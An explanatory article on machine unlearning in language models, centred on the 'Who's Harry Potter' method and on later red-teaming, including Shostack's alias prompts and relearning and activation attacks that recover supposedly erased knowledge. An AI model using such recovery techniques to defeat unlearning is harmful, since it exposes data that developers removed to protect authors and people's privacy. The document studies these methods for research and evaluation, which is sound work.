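# Unlearning by replacing names with generic terms, and the problem of listing every alias

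## Unlearning in language models and the many ways to refer to one thing

Machine unlearning is the attempt to make a trained model forget something it has learned, such as the contents of a book or a person's private details. Early work dealt mostly with classifiers and the deletion of individual records, while much of the recent work concerns large language models, the systems behind chatbots. *Who's Harry Potter?* (Eldan and Russinovich, 2023) introduced an early method for these models, WHP, which replaced about 1,500 names and expressions from the Harry Potter novels with ordinary ones and used the altered text to train Meta's Llama 2 to forget the books. WHP depends on this list, but people can refer to almost anything without using a name on it.

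### How a language model produces text

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to each token that might come next. A common English word is usually one token, while the German *Energieinhalt* is three in an example from Jurafsky and Martin's textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (2026). Llama 2 can encode "Harry" in two ways, depending on whether a space comes before it, so even one name on a list may correspond to more than one sequence of tokens.

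To write a sentence, the model computes the probabilities for the next token, picks one, adds it to the text and starts again. After the words "Harry Potter studies", the version of Llama 2 that Eldan and Russinovich used gives "magic" a probability of about 22%, "at" about 17% and "the" about 9%. Behind these probabilities lie logits, which are raw scores, one for each token in the model's vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the logits $z$ into probabilities:

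$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Only the differences between logits matter. Adding 1 to a token's logit makes that token about 2.7 times as likely relative to any other.

A model's weights, the numbers inside the network that turn the input into logits, hold what it has learned. Developers first set them by pretraining. The model predicts an enormous body of text token by token, and at each step an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the correct token more probable. Fine-tuning continues this process on a smaller, selected body of text to change a particular aspect of the model's behaviour. The developer decides which token counts as correct, and WHP relies on being able to choose a different token from the one that came next in the original text.

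### Exact and approximate unlearning

Developers have legal reasons to make a model forget some of its training data. Authors have sued OpenAI and Meta over copyright, and Article 17 of the European Union's data protection regulation gives people a right to have their personal data erased. How far that right applies to trained models is still debated.

The cleanest solution is to delete the data and train a new model from scratch on the rest. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, build their definition of unlearning on this idea. Call the training data $D$ and the part to forget $F$. Training involves chance, for instance in the order of the examples, so the same data can yield many slightly different models, some more probable than others. An unlearning procedure is exact if the models it produces follow the same probability distribution as models trained on $D$ without $F$. It is approximate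 if the two distributions are merely close:

$$\mathrm{Dist}\big(\mathcal{L}(\Theta'),\, \mathcal{L}(\Theta_R)\big) \le \tau$$

Here $\Theta'$ is the model after unlearning, $\Theta_R$ is a model retrained without $F$, $\mathcal{L}$ stands for the distribution of each, and $\tau$ is the largest distance allowed. The distance may be between the models' weights or between their behaviour on some range of prompts. In practice, approximate unlearning means adjusting the existing model, usually by fine-tuning, to imitate a retrained model that does not exist.

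Nobody has made such a model because training it would take too much computation. Pretraining the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, now a small model, took more than 184,000 GPU-hours, according to Eldan and Russinovich, or 21 years on a single graphics processor. Their own fine-tuning run took about one GPU-hour. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, add that many thousands of people might ask for deletions, and that a developer who pooled the requests would still have to retrain repeatedly. Some exact methods need less computation. *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) describes one called SISA, which splits the data into shards so that a deletion requires less retraining. But as Bogen and colleagues note, a developer must train the model this way from the start, so such methods cannot help with existing models. Approximate methods are therefore the most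 common for large models, and most of them offer no formal guarantee, according to the survey *SoK* (2026).

The definition leaves open what belongs in $F$. The thing to forget, called the unlearn target, may be a body of text such as seven novels, or it may be a person or a whole fictional world, and removing the text may not remove the person or the world. If Meta retrained Llama 2 without the novels, the new model could probably still identify Lord Voldemort, because the training data would still contain reviews, fan sites and encyclopedia articles about them. Bogen and colleagues give a similar example. A developer who deletes every copyrighted image of Spider-Man they can find may leave in photographs of people in Halloween costumes, but deleting everything about spiders, comic books and the colours red and blue would remove far more than intended. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From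 Untraining* (2026) proposes separate words for the two aims. "Untraining" cancels the effect of the given examples, while "unlearning" uses the examples to remove a whole concept, since nobody can list every instance of it.

Eldan and Russinovich state the narrower aim of imitating a model retrained without the books, but they test for any familiarity with Harry Potter's world. They had no access to Llama 2's training data, so they could not have produced the retrained model for comparison. Yoon and colleagues call WHP "knowledge editing" rather than "unlearning", though most of the literature uses "unlearning" more loosely.

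### Three things a test may find

If an unlearned model gives a wrong answer when asked who Lord Voldemort is, this shows only that it fails to answer that question correctly. Many published scores measure only this kind of failure, for instance by counting the words that the output shares with the correct answer. Yoon and colleagues point out that a model that refuses every question can bring such a score close to zero and appear successful, even though a properly retrained model might still get some answers partly right.

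A stronger finding would be that no prompt can make the model reveal the information. Experiments cannot prove this, because there are always more prompts to try, and a single success would refute it. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) mainly distinguishes between concealed knowledge, which a prompt, password or other trigger can recover without changing the weights, and erased knowledge, which no such trigger can recover. The paper acknowledges that light fine-tuning may still bring back some "erased" knowledge, so its definition does not require the information to be absent from the weights, which would be the strongest finding.

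There is a good deal of evidence that current unlearning methods leave knowledge in the model's weights. Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, describe an attack by Łucki and colleagues on unlearning of hazardous biology. The attackers altered the signals passing through the network as it ran, without changing its weights. Accuracy on the test questions rose to 64.7%, against 64.4% before unlearning, so the knowledge must still have been in the weights. Shankar and colleagues also reviewed three families of methods and found none that made a model equivalent to one trained without the data. *Erase or Hide?* (2025) suggests this happens because unlearning tends to produce neurons that lower the probability of the answer, while leaving the neurons that carried the knowledge largely unchanged.

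This evidence mostly concerns methods other than WHP, though Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024) did test WHP in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* and recovered forgotten content through relearning, which is brief further training after unlearning. All of the evidence is indirect, because researchers cannot directly inspect a large model to see whether it still stores knowledge of Voldemort. For this reason, Kodama, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability*, studied two-layer networks, where they could read the stored knowledge from the weights.

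A correct answer can also mislead, because a model may produce it without having retained the removed data. Bogen and colleagues observe that a model may produce a phone number missing from its training data because it has learned from other numbers what phone numbers look like, even if the developer removed that number. The user's prompt may also supply the missing information. If a question mentions a boy wizard, a scar and an enemy whose name nobody dares to speak, a model never trained on the Harry Potter books might continue the story plausibly. Tests that use detailed hints need such a model, or a substitute, as a control.

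### The ways to refer to Lord Voldemort

Two expressions corefer when they refer to the same thing. Jurafsky and Martin illustrate this with an invented sentence of business news that refers to one executive as "Victoria Chen", "CFO of Megabucks Banking", "her" and "the 38-year-old", of which only the first is a name. Harry Potter's enemy is a richer example because J. K. Rowling gave him two names and made most of her characters afraid to say one of them.

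| Kind of reference | Example |
|---|---|
| Full name | Lord Voldemort |
| Short form | Voldemort |
| Birth name | Tom Marvolo Riddle |
| Epithet | You-Know-Who; He-Who-Must-Not-Be-Named; the Dark Lord |
| Description | the wizard who left a baby with a lightning-shaped scar |
| Associated word | Horcrux; Death Eaters; Nagini |
| Translation | Tom Elvis Jedusor (his birth name in French) |
| Picture | a film still of Ralph Fiennes in the part |

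An alias is any other name for the same target, including short forms, birth names, epithets and translated names. Some aliases are much easier to list than others. A search for "Voldemort" also finds "Lord Voldemort", but not "Tom Riddle". Albus Dumbledore, the headmaster in the novels, calls him "Tom", a name many other people share. An extract that Eldan and Russinovich print from WHP's own list even gives "Tom" as the neutral substitute for "Ron", although "Tom" is also an alias of Voldemort. "The Dark Lord" consists of ordinary English words and can also refer to Tolkien's Sauron.

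Translation adds more aliases, and the Harry Potter series exists in 85 languages. "Tom Marvolo Riddle" is an anagram of "I am Lord Voldemort", so translators have often changed the birth name to make the anagram work in their own language. The French name, for example, rearranges into "Je suis Voldemort".

A list of descriptions can never be complete, since anyone can make up a new one from any fact in the books. An associated word such as "Horcrux", an object in which a wizard hides a piece of his soul, does not refer to Voldemort, but it appears so often in text about him that it can make a model associate it with him. A picture contains no words for a list to match, but this matters only for models that accept images, which Llama 2 does not.

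Models can learn that all these expressions refer to the same thing because of how they are trained. Jurafsky and Martin explain this through the distributional hypothesis, which holds that words with similar neighbours tend to have similar meanings. A model trained to predict words learns these similarities without anyone labelling them. Interpretability researchers, who study the inner workings of models, have also found that networks represent coreference, with some components linking a later mention of a person to an earlier one. After training on enough text about Voldemort, a model will predict many of the same continuations for "You-Know-Who" as for his name.

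This causes trouble in two places for a method that relies on a list. WHP swaps each listed expression for a generic one, has the original model predict what comes next in the altered text, and trains the model to make those predictions after the original text. An unlisted reference is any expression that leads the model to the target but is not on the list. The first problem arises during training, because unlisted references remain in the altered text. If the list contained "Voldemort" but not "You-Know-Who", a good deal of dialogue would still point to him, and the original model's predictions could still come straight from the books.

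The other problem arises after unlearning, when a user's prompt contains a reference that wasn't on the list. Eldan and Russinovich asked their unlearned model to complete a sentence about the wizarding world's insult for people with non-magical parents. The prompt named no character, but the model answered "Mudblood", as the original model had. They warn that Harry Potter is so common in training data that even a slight hint might trigger related completions.

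Unlearning could still mostly succeed even if the list misses some aliases. If a model handles "You-Know-Who" and "Voldemort" in much the same way, training that changes its response to one may also change its response to the other. Only tests with unlisted references can show how far this effect spreads.

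## The 2023 experiment: making Llama 2 forget the Harry Potter books

WHP fine-tunes Llama 2 on the Harry Potter books with altered labels, and most of the work is choosing which token to label as correct at each point in the text. Eldan and Russinovich, both of Microsoft, announced the method in a blog post on 4 October 2023. They used the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2, which had learned the books well. Given only the words "When Harry went back to school that fall", it continued with a detailed story set in Rowling's world. They cite reports that Meta's training data included books3, a dataset of copyrighted books that also contains novels by one of them.

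### Why penalising correct predictions fails

Eldan and Russinovich report that gradient ascent, the obvious way to make a model forget a text, gave poor results for Harry Potter. Ordinary training adjusts a model's weights to lower the loss, a number that is small when the model gives the correct next token a high probability. Gradient ascent adjusts the weights to raise the loss on the text instead. Other researchers had used it with some success to remove private information, but Eldan and Russinovich give two examples of what goes wrong with the books.

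In one example, Harry Potter walks up to someone and says, "Hello. My name is". If the next word in the book is "Harry", gradient ascent penalises the model for predicting it. But any English speaker could have guessed that word, because the sentence has just named the speaker. The penalty would damage the model's understanding of the phrase "my name is" and do little to its knowledge of the books. Predicting most tokens in a novel likewise takes only a knowledge of English.

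The other example is the phrase "Harry Potter's two best friends are". The baseline model, Llama 2 before unlearning, gives almost all the probability to "Ron" and "Hermione". Making "Ron" unlikely would take many training steps, and the model would then answer "Hermione" instead.

The slow start follows from the loss function. If the correct token has probability $p$, the loss is $-\log p$, and its derivative with respect to that token's logit is $p - 1$. At a probability of 0.99, gradient ascent pushes the logit down with a strength of only 0.01, compared with 0.5 at a probability of 0.5. The push gets stronger as the token becomes less likely, and because $-\log p$ has no upper limit, nothing stops it once the model has forgotten enough. In *Crossing the Margin Cliff*, Yin, Liu and colleagues (2026) report that gradient ascent ruins a model's general usefulness within tens of steps. In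 *Is Gradient Ascent Really Necessary?*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared raising and lowering the loss on TOFU, a benchmark about invented authors, and found that raising it did more damage at every weighting they tried.

In *MUSE*, Lee, Huang and colleagues (2024) also tested unlearning directly on the Harry Potter books. They took a model that had not seen the novels in pretraining, fine-tuned it on the books and on articles from a Harry Potter fan wiki, and then tried to remove the books while keeping the articles. Before unlearning, the model scored 59.4 out of 100 on questions about the books and 66.9 on questions about the articles. Gradient ascent brought both scores to zero. Two variants with an extra term to protect the articles left the article score at 10.7 and 37.2.

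Eldan and Russinovich wanted to give the model a plausible alternative to "Ron" that had nothing to do with Harry Potter. For every token in the books, they tried to work out the "generic prediction", which is what a model that had never read the books would have predicted in its place. They estimated this from the models they had, by combining two methods.

### Learning the books better in order to forget them

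The first way starts by training the baseline model further on the unlearn target. The result is the reinforced model, which knows the books in more detail and turns to them with less prompting. It completes "His best friends were" with Ron and Hermione, and "The scar on his" with "forehead", although neither prompt mentions Harry Potter. If a token's logit rises during this extra training, the token probably has something to do with the books. Eldan and Russinovich use this to estimate the generic prediction:

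$$v_{\text{generic}} = v_{\text{baseline}} - \alpha\,\mathrm{ReLU}\big(v_{\text{reinforced}} - v_{\text{baseline}}\big)$$

Each $v$ is a list of logits. The function ReLU turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the others unchanged, and $\alpha$ is a positive number that sets the strength of the correction. If the extra training raised a token's logit by 2 and $\alpha$ is 5, the formula lowers the baseline logit by 10. If the extra training lowered a token's logit, the formula keeps the baseline value. An earlier version without ReLU would have raised the logits of such tokens, but Eldan and Russinovich dropped it because adding ReLU seemed to give better results.

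They describe two weaknesses of this approach. One is that the extra training may change the ranking of two tokens from the books. In their example, Harry leaves Dumbledore's office and goes to find one of his friends. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the baseline model gives "Ron" a logit of 10 and "Hermione" 9, while the reinforced model gives them 10 and 11. With $\alpha = 5$, "Hermione" drops to −1 and "Ron" stays at 10, so the formula makes "Ron" more probable than before.

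The other weakness appears when a prompt already contains a major character's name, as in "Harry Potter's two best friends are". The baseline model gives the completion from the books such a high probability that further training hardly changes it, so the formula has almost nothing to subtract.

Later work has also taught models more in order to make them forget. Huang and colleagues train a model to memorise the unwanted text, but then move the weights, rather than the logits, in the opposite direction. Their best version scored 0.068 for forgetting on TOFU, compared with 0.014 for gradient ascent and 1 for a retrained model. When Lee and colleagues tried a simpler subtraction of weights on the Harry Potter books, the model still reproduced the text almost word for word.

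### The dictionary

The second way to estimate the generic prediction is to change the text so that the baseline model doesn't recognize it as being about Harry Potter. After "Harry Potter studies", Llama 2 tends to predict magic or wizardry. If an ordinary name replaces "Harry Potter", it may predict art or the sciences.

Eldan and Russinovich reject making this change inside the model, by giving "Harry" the same internal representation as "Jon", because the stories would still be there. A user could make the same substitution in a prompt, get the plot out and change the names back. They want the model to lose the link between "Harry Potter" and "magic" or "Hogwarts". It therefore has to train on text in which some of the linked expressions keep their original form while others are replaced by generic ones.

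To find the expressions, they gave random passages of the unlearn target to GPT-4, which was then OpenAI's leading model. They told it to list the names, entities and other expressions peculiar to the text, and to suggest for each an alternative that would fit the passage without being unique to the books. Every passage yielded a small dictionary, and joined together these came to about 1,500 entries. Eldan and Russinovich call the expressions to replace anchor terms and the replacements generic translations. The extract they print includes these pairs:

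| Anchor term | Generic translation |
|---|---|
| Harry | Jon |
| Hogwarts | Mystic Academy |
| Slytherin | Serpent House |
| Quidditch | Skyball |
| Apparition | Teleportation |
| Splinch | Fragment |
| house-elves | magic servants |
| Felix Felicis | Fortune Elixir |

Besides characters, the list covers places, a sport, spells and even a whole sentence. That sentence, the password to a magic map, is replaced with a heartfelt promise to cause mischief. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) counts 1,862 different entities in the seven novels. Comparing that count with the size of the list doesn't show how many names GPT-4 missed, because the list also contains phrases that are not entities, and the count may include ordinary things that need no replacement.

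Many of the translations are not fully neutral. A story about magic servants at the Mystic Academy is still a fantasy story about a school of magic, and the baseline model will continue it as one. This probably explains some of the unlearned model's odder answers. When Eldan and Russinovich asked it to name the imposing building on Diagon Alley that goblins run (Gringotts Bank in the books), it answered "the Academy of Magic".

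### From translated text to training labels

With the dictionary and the reinforced model in hand, Eldan and Russinovich's program produces the training data as follows.

1. It cuts the unlearn target into blocks of 512 tokens.
2. It goes through each block from left to right, copying ordinary tokens and writing the generic translation wherever it finds an anchor term. Since a term and its translation may differ in length, it also records which position in the translated block matches which position in the original.
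3. The baseline model processes the translated block and produces logits for the next token at every position.
4. The reinforced model does the same with the original block.
5. The program combines the two sets of logits and takes the token with the highest result as the label for that position.
6. It stores the labels together with the original block.

Eldan and Russinovich then fine-tune the baseline model with the original text as input and these labels as the correct answers. The input still contains "Harry", "Ron" and "Hogwarts", but the model is trained to continue as if the text were about Jon, Tom and the Mystic Academy.

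The program's version of the formula differs from the one above in an important respect. In place of $v_{\text{baseline}}$ it uses the baseline model's logits on the translated text:

$$v_{\text{generic}} = v_{\text{translated}} - \alpha\,\mathrm{ReLU}\big(v_{\text{reinforced}} - v_{\text{translated}}\big)$$

The difference in brackets now reflects both the extra training and the restored names, which largely repairs both weaknesses. The baseline model may assign "Ron" a probability close to 1 in a passage about Harry Potter, but a much lower one in a passage about Jon. The gap between the two logits is therefore large, and the formula subtracts a large amount. "Ron" and "Hermione" both have higher logits in the original text than in the translated one, so the formula can lower both.

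For example, with invented logits and $\alpha = 5$, suppose the original text is "Harry Potter studies" and the translated text has a generic name in place of "Harry Potter".

| Next token | Baseline model on translated text | Reinforced model on original text | Generic prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| magic | 1 | 9 | 1 − 5 × (9 − 1) = −39 |
| law | 3 | 2 | 3 − 5 × 0 = 3 |

The logit for "law" is lower in the reinforced model, so ReLU sets the difference to zero and the logit for "law" stays at 3. This is the higher result, so "law" becomes the label, and fine-tuning trains the model to continue "Harry Potter studies" with "law".

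Suppose the program had used the baseline model's logits on the original text, and these were 8.5 for "magic" and 2.5 for "law". The formula would lower "magic" to 8.5 − 5 × 0.5 = 6 and leave "law" at 2.5, so the label would still be "magic".

In the table, the translated text favours "law" even without the subtraction. The reinforced model matters more where the translation keeps too much of the original. If a passage about magic servants gave "magic" a logit of 4, "magic" would beat "law" on the translated text alone. The subtraction lowers it to 4 − 5 × 5 = −21.

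Eldan and Russinovich print part of a real training block, from a scene in which the three friends search for a small golden cup. Where Hermione clutches at Ron, the label replaces "Ron" with "her". Where Harry speaks, the label is "Jack", and where the characters direct their wands into every corner, it is "gaze". The first piece of "Ravenclaw" becomes "the". None of these labels matches the translation in the printed extract of the dictionary. This is as intended, because the dictionary only disguises the text, and the label is whatever the model predicts from the disguised version.

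### A name that changes in mid-sentence

Replacing names creates a problem when the same name comes up twice. For example, Harry might go up to someone and say, "Hi, my name is Harry". In the translated text he is Jon throughout, so the baseline model rightly predicts that he will introduce himself as Jon. But that prediction becomes the label for the original text, where he is still Harry. A model trained on that label would learn that a boy called Harry says, "Hi, my name is Jon". Eldan and Russinovich found that training on such labels made the model's completions inconsistent.

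They made two changes. First, once an anchor term has appeared in a block, its later appearances no longer count towards the loss, so the model isn't trained on the second "Harry" in the sentence. Second, they lower the logits of the translations of anchor terms that have already appeared, so after the first "Harry", "Jon" is less likely to be the label anywhere in the rest of the block. The second change is useful because the baseline model might predict "Jon" where the book has another word, such as "he", and the first change would not prevent that.

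Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Who's Harry Potter*, think the problem comes from a missing step. In their description of WHP, the teacher is the set of next-token probabilities that the original model produces after reading the changed names, and the student is the model trained to imitate those probabilities on the original text. They think WHP should put the original name back into the teacher's predictions before training the student on them. "Jon" would then become "Harry" again, and there would be no inconsistency to suppress.

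### Training data and settings

The unlearn target consisted of the novels themselves, at 2.1 million tokens, and another million tokens of synthetic text about them, such as discussions, blog posts and wiki-like entries. Eldan and Russinovich used it to train the reinforced model and again, with the new labels, to carry out the unlearning. The settings were similar in the two cases:

| Setting | Reinforced model | Unlearned model |
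|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Llama 2 7B chat | Llama 2 7B chat |
| Labels | the actual next tokens | generic predictions, with $\alpha = 5$ |
| Passes through the data | 3 | 2 |
| Learning rate | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁶ |
| Batch size | 8, over 16 accumulated batches | 8, over 16 accumulated batches |

The learning rate controls how far the weights move at each step. With these batch sizes, each step covers 128 blocks, or about 65,000 tokens. The model card on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, lists 120 steps and 4 million fine-tuning tokens for the released version. At that step size, 120 steps make about two passes through 4 million tokens, though the paper gives a somewhat smaller dataset of 3.1 million. The run took half an hour on four A100 processors, which is two GPU-hours, while the paper's abstract gives one.

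Eldan and Russinovich also tried the method on Phi-1.5, a 1.3-billion-parameter Microsoft model trained entirely on synthetic text. They first added the Harry Potter material to its training data so that there would be something to unlearn. They describe the results as very similar to those for Llama 2 but do not print them. The omission is unfortunate because a version of Phi-1.5 without the added material would have been close to the retrained model that nobody could make for Llama 2. Comparing the two versions could have shown whether WHP came near its stated aim.

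### How Eldan and Russinovich measured forgetting

Their main measure is a score called Familiarity, which rates how much Harry Potter content appears in a model's completions. To write the test prompts, GPT-4 received 300 chunks of the books, each 300 words long, and turned each into an unfinished sentence that hinted at the source. Some hints were obvious, such as a main character's name, and others were as faint as a three-headed dog. The model under test completed all 300 sentences. GPT-4 then compared every completion with its prompt and sorted it into one of four categories:

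- explicit names or other details unique to the books
- themes typical of the books, such as wizards, when the prompt had not hinted at them
- something that could be a lucky guess
- no sign of familiarity

Only references missing from the prompt counted. The first category earned five points, the second earned one and the other two earned nothing:

$$\text{Familiarity} = \frac{5\,n_{\text{explicit}} + n_{\text{thematic}}}{N}$$

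Eldan and Russinovich do not state the divisor $N$. If it was the number of prompts, 300, the original model's score of 0.290 would mean 87 points, and at most 17 of its completions could have contained an explicit reference. That seems too few for a model that knew the books so well. If $N$ was the highest possible total, 1,500, as many as 87 completions could have contained one, which is easier to believe.

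A second version of Familiarity uses probabilities. For 30 of the prompts, the researchers sorted the likely next tokens by hand into those specific to Harry Potter and generic ones. The score is the total probability of the specific tokens, averaged over the prompts. It can detect knowledge that a single completion happens not to reveal, but only in the prediction of the next token.

Eldan and Russinovich admit that GPT-4 was not accurate as a judge. They used it to search for good settings, then inspected the final model's completions by hand. In *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs*, Lynch, Guo and colleagues (2024) suspect that the Familiarity metric overstates how well WHP works, because a high score requires the terms that WHP trains the model to avoid.

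### What the unlearned model produced

Completion Familiarity fell from 0.290 to 0.007 over 120 steps. If the divisor was 1,500, a score of 0.007 means about two completions with explicit references, or ten with thematic ones. The scores appear below with the probabilities of three tokens associated with the books. These are "magic" after "Harry Potter studies", the first piece of "Dumbledore" after a sentence about Harry climbing the headmaster's tower to speak to a professor, and the first piece of "forehead" after a sentence about a scar in a Defence Against the Dark Arts class.

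| Steps | Familiarity (completions) | Familiarity (probabilities) | "magic" | "Dumbledore" | "forehead" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.290 | 0.244 | 22% | 72% | 100% |
| 20 | 0.040 | 0.062 | 22% | 13% | 68% |
| 40 | 0.020 | 0.022 | 18% | 0% | 44% |
| 80 | 0.007 | 0.011 | 8% | 0% | 26% |
| 120 | 0.007 | 0.006 | 0% | 0% | 19% |

Familiarity fell mostly in the first 20 steps, when "magic" had barely changed. "Dumbledore" was gone by step 40, and the first piece of "Gringotts" disappeared about as fast. The ordinary words lasted longer. After 120 steps the model still gave "forehead" a 19% chance, although "hand" was now more likely, at 62%. These are only a few prompts, but they suggest that the model lost the distinctive names faster than the everyday words that go with them in the books.

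The unlearned model made up answers to questions about the books. When asked who Harry Potter is, it described a British actor, writer and director. In a sample on the Hugging Face card, he is a 25-year-old Australian with type 1 diabetes. His two best friends became "a talking cat and a dragon", and when a prompt began with Ron and Hermione going somewhere, they went to the park to play basketball. In their blog post, Eldan and Russinovich argue that WHP did not cause this behavior, since Llama 2 tends to make up answers about unfamiliar names. A model that had never been trained on the books might well do the same. But made-up biographies would be a separate problem for someone using WHP to protect a real person.

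The model lost little general ability. Over the 120 steps, its scores on seven standard tests of reasoning and common sense fell by 0.6 to 2.6 percentage points. None of these tests covers literature or fantasy, where side effects would be most likely.

### Removing one component at a time

Eldan and Russinovich tested the reinforced model and the dictionary separately to find out whether WHP needs both. With the reinforced model alone, they write, Familiarity "never dropped by more than a factor of 0.3", whatever settings they chose. This could mean either that the score never fell by more than 30%, and so stayed above about 0.20, or that it never fell below 30% of its original value, about 0.09. Even the lower figure is more than ten times the 0.007 that the full method reached. The reinforced model alone also failed completely on simple prompts such as "Harry Potter's best friends are",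 as expected from the second weakness of the original formula.

Later results from Lee and colleagues fit this finding. The method they call WHP is only the subtraction, without ReLU, applied to the probabilities while the model generates text. It uses no dictionary and no fine-tuning. Their model's score on questions about the Harry Potter books fell from 59.4 to 55.7, while a model trained without the books scored 28.9. Verbatim copying fell much further, from 99.8 to 18.0, close to the 14.3 of the model trained without the books. The subtraction therefore disrupted the exact wording but left most of the knowledge in place. On BBC news articles, it removed the knowledge, but the score on articles the model was meant to remember fell by nearly half.

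The dictionary alone did much better. With $\alpha$ set to zero, Eldan and Russinovich could bring Familiarity down to the same level as with the full method, but at a higher price in general ability:

| Test | Before unlearning | Full method | Dictionary alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.440 | 0.414 | 0.40 |
| ARC-Easy | 0.744 | 0.724 | 0.70 |
| BoolQ | 0.807 | 0.796 | 0.79 |
| HellaSwag | 0.577 | 0.557 | 0.54 |
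| OpenBookQA | 0.338 | 0.328 | 0.33 |
| PIQA | 0.767 | 0.760 | 0.75 |
| WinoGrande | 0.663 | 0.657 | 0.61 |

The average loss is about 3 percentage points with the dictionary alone and 1.4 with both components. The largest difference is on WinoGrande, a test of working out what a pronoun refers to. The dictionary can therefore do the forgetting by itself, and the reinforced model mainly reduces the damage. This matters for using WHP on another target, because the component responsible for most of the forgetting depends on a list of terms.

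Later papers use the name WHP for different versions of the method. Lee and colleagues tested the subtraction under that name, while Liu and colleagues use it for the replacement of names and leave out the reinforced model. A poor result for one version does not necessarily apply to the other, or to the model that Eldan and Russinovich released.

### Leaks and limits that Eldan and Russinovich conceded

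Eldan and Russinovich found no trace of Harry Potter in the vast majority of answers to their own prompts, but they found a few leaks. Besides the insult "Mudblood", the clearest came when they asked the model for famous fictional schools. The list began with "Hogwarts School for Magic", listed as part of a series called "Harry Hex".

They point out that nobody would need to read the novels to know these words, and suspect that the model learned them from material that the unlearn target did not cover, such as pages about merchandise or the theme park. But both words occur throughout the novels, and "Hogwarts" was in the dictionary, so a gap in the dictionary cannot explain why it leaked. More likely, the unlearn target lacked the right contexts. WHP changes what the model predicts after passages like those in the training text, and a request for a list of fictional schools is not much like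 those passages.

The method can also remove too much. In their paper, Eldan and Russinovich warn that the model may forget the Wikipedia article about the books, which they call an unwanted side effect. The Hugging Face card, however, describes removing knowledge from Wikipedia as part of the goal. Eldan and Russinovich suggest fine-tuning the unlearned model on whatever it should still know. This could be risky, because Hu and colleagues later restored forgotten content with brief further training.

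*Obliviate* (Russinovich and Salem, 2025) avoids the conflict by aiming only to stop a model from copying passages, while letting it keep its knowledge of Harry Potter. The method needs no dictionary. At regular intervals in a memorised text, it removes the correct token from the model's ten most likely predictions and trains the model on the rest. Applied to the sentence about Harry's best friends, this might well have moved the model from "Ron" to "Hermione", which would be a failure for WHP but is enough to break up a copied passage. On extracts from well-known books, the longest sequence shared by the output and the original fell to between two and five words.

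Eldan and Russinovich also had doubts about the dictionary, because GPT-4's knowledge of the Harry Potter books may have helped it recognise the distinctive terms and suggest good replacements. It might do worse with an obscure novel or a company's private documents. They mentioned preliminary experiments in which GPT-4 could still extract entities without such knowledge. They also suggested a simpler check, which would count short sequences of words and look for those unusually frequent in the unlearn target, but they left a proper study to others.

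Non-fiction may be even harder to unlearn. The Harry Potter books are full of invented words, which Eldan and Russinovich concede probably helped them. A textbook has far fewer unique expressions, and much of what it teaches can be put in ordinary language. It is hard to see what one would replace in a chapter on supply and demand, since the terms are in general use and the knowledge lies in how they relate. Eldan and Russinovich say only that the method would need adapting.

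They also acknowledged that their evaluation used only prompts they had written or commissioned themselves, and that a determined attacker might find knowledge these prompts did not. They compared finding such knowledge to jailbreaking, the search for prompts that get around a model's restrictions, and thought outsiders should take part. So they released the model and invited people in the blog post to "try to recover the erased knowledge". Microsoft was still offering the model in its Azure catalogue in August 2025. An early response was *The Boy Who Survived* (2024), whose subtitle describes removing Harry Potter from a language model as "harder than reported".

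## Ten prompts that avoided the obvious names

Adam Shostack, who wrote a textbook on computer security, accepted the invitation in early 2024. His paper, *The Boy Who Survived*, describes ten short queries to the released model, none containing the words "Harry Potter". Two of the answers named Harry Potter anyway, and two more came close.

### Three strategies and ten answers

Shostack was curious about how the model would handle phrases that people strongly associate with the books. He prepared three strategies:

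- archetypes, such as a boy under the stairs or a boy who survived a wizard's attack
- terms that Eldan and Russinovich might have missed, namely "muggle", the novels' word for a person without magic, and "mudblood"
- phrases they probably couldn't eliminate, such as "he who shall not be named"

He used "archetype" to mean an idea that a cluster of related words can express, while a phrase is a specific sequence of tokens. He slightly misremembered the phrase about Voldemort, which is "He-Who-Must-Not-Be-Named" in the novels, so his version was probably missing from the dictionary even if the correct one was in it.

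He ran the tests on a 2019 iMac. He downloaded the model from Hugging Face, converted it for Ollama, a program that runs language models on personal computers, and left every setting at its default. With these settings Ollama picks tokens partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different answers.

| Subject of the prompt | Output | Shostack's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| A story about a boy who lived under the stairs | Timmy finds a hidden passage and makes it his playground | No mention |
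| The boy who survived an evil wizard's attack | Nothing | No mention |
| The same prompt again | Jack, aged 10, is attacked on a camping trip | No mention |
| Whether the model knows what a mudblood is | A creature with the power of light and dark magic | No mention |
| Whether it knows what a muggle is | Advice to ask a fan of "the harry harris series by jasper fforde" | Implicit |
| The same prompt again | A non-magical person in the Harry Potter books "by Terry Pratchett" | Explicit |
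| What it knows about "he who shall not be named" | Voldemar Grunther, from the video game series *The Elder Scrolls* | Implicit |
| The same phrase in a shorter prompt | Eight works, beginning with "the Harry Potter series by Michael Scott" | Explicit |
| What a mudblood is | A player below level 50 in the game *Final Fantasy XIV* | No mention |
| A definition of mudblood and the slur's most popular use | An insult for people of mixed or impure ancestry | Excluded |

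Shostack excluded the last answer because his prompt had called the word a slur. That hint, together with the "blood" in "mudblood", might have let a model that knew nothing of the books give the same answer. He still gives the total as ten, but two of the prompts appear twice, so only eight were different.

### What the model still connected

The "muggle" answer is the clearest of the ten. The model correctly defined the word and said it came from the Harry Potter books, but credited the books to Terry Pratchett, another British fantasy novelist. A model that had never encountered Harry Potter could hardly have guessed the title from the word "muggle", so the link between the two had survived the unlearning.

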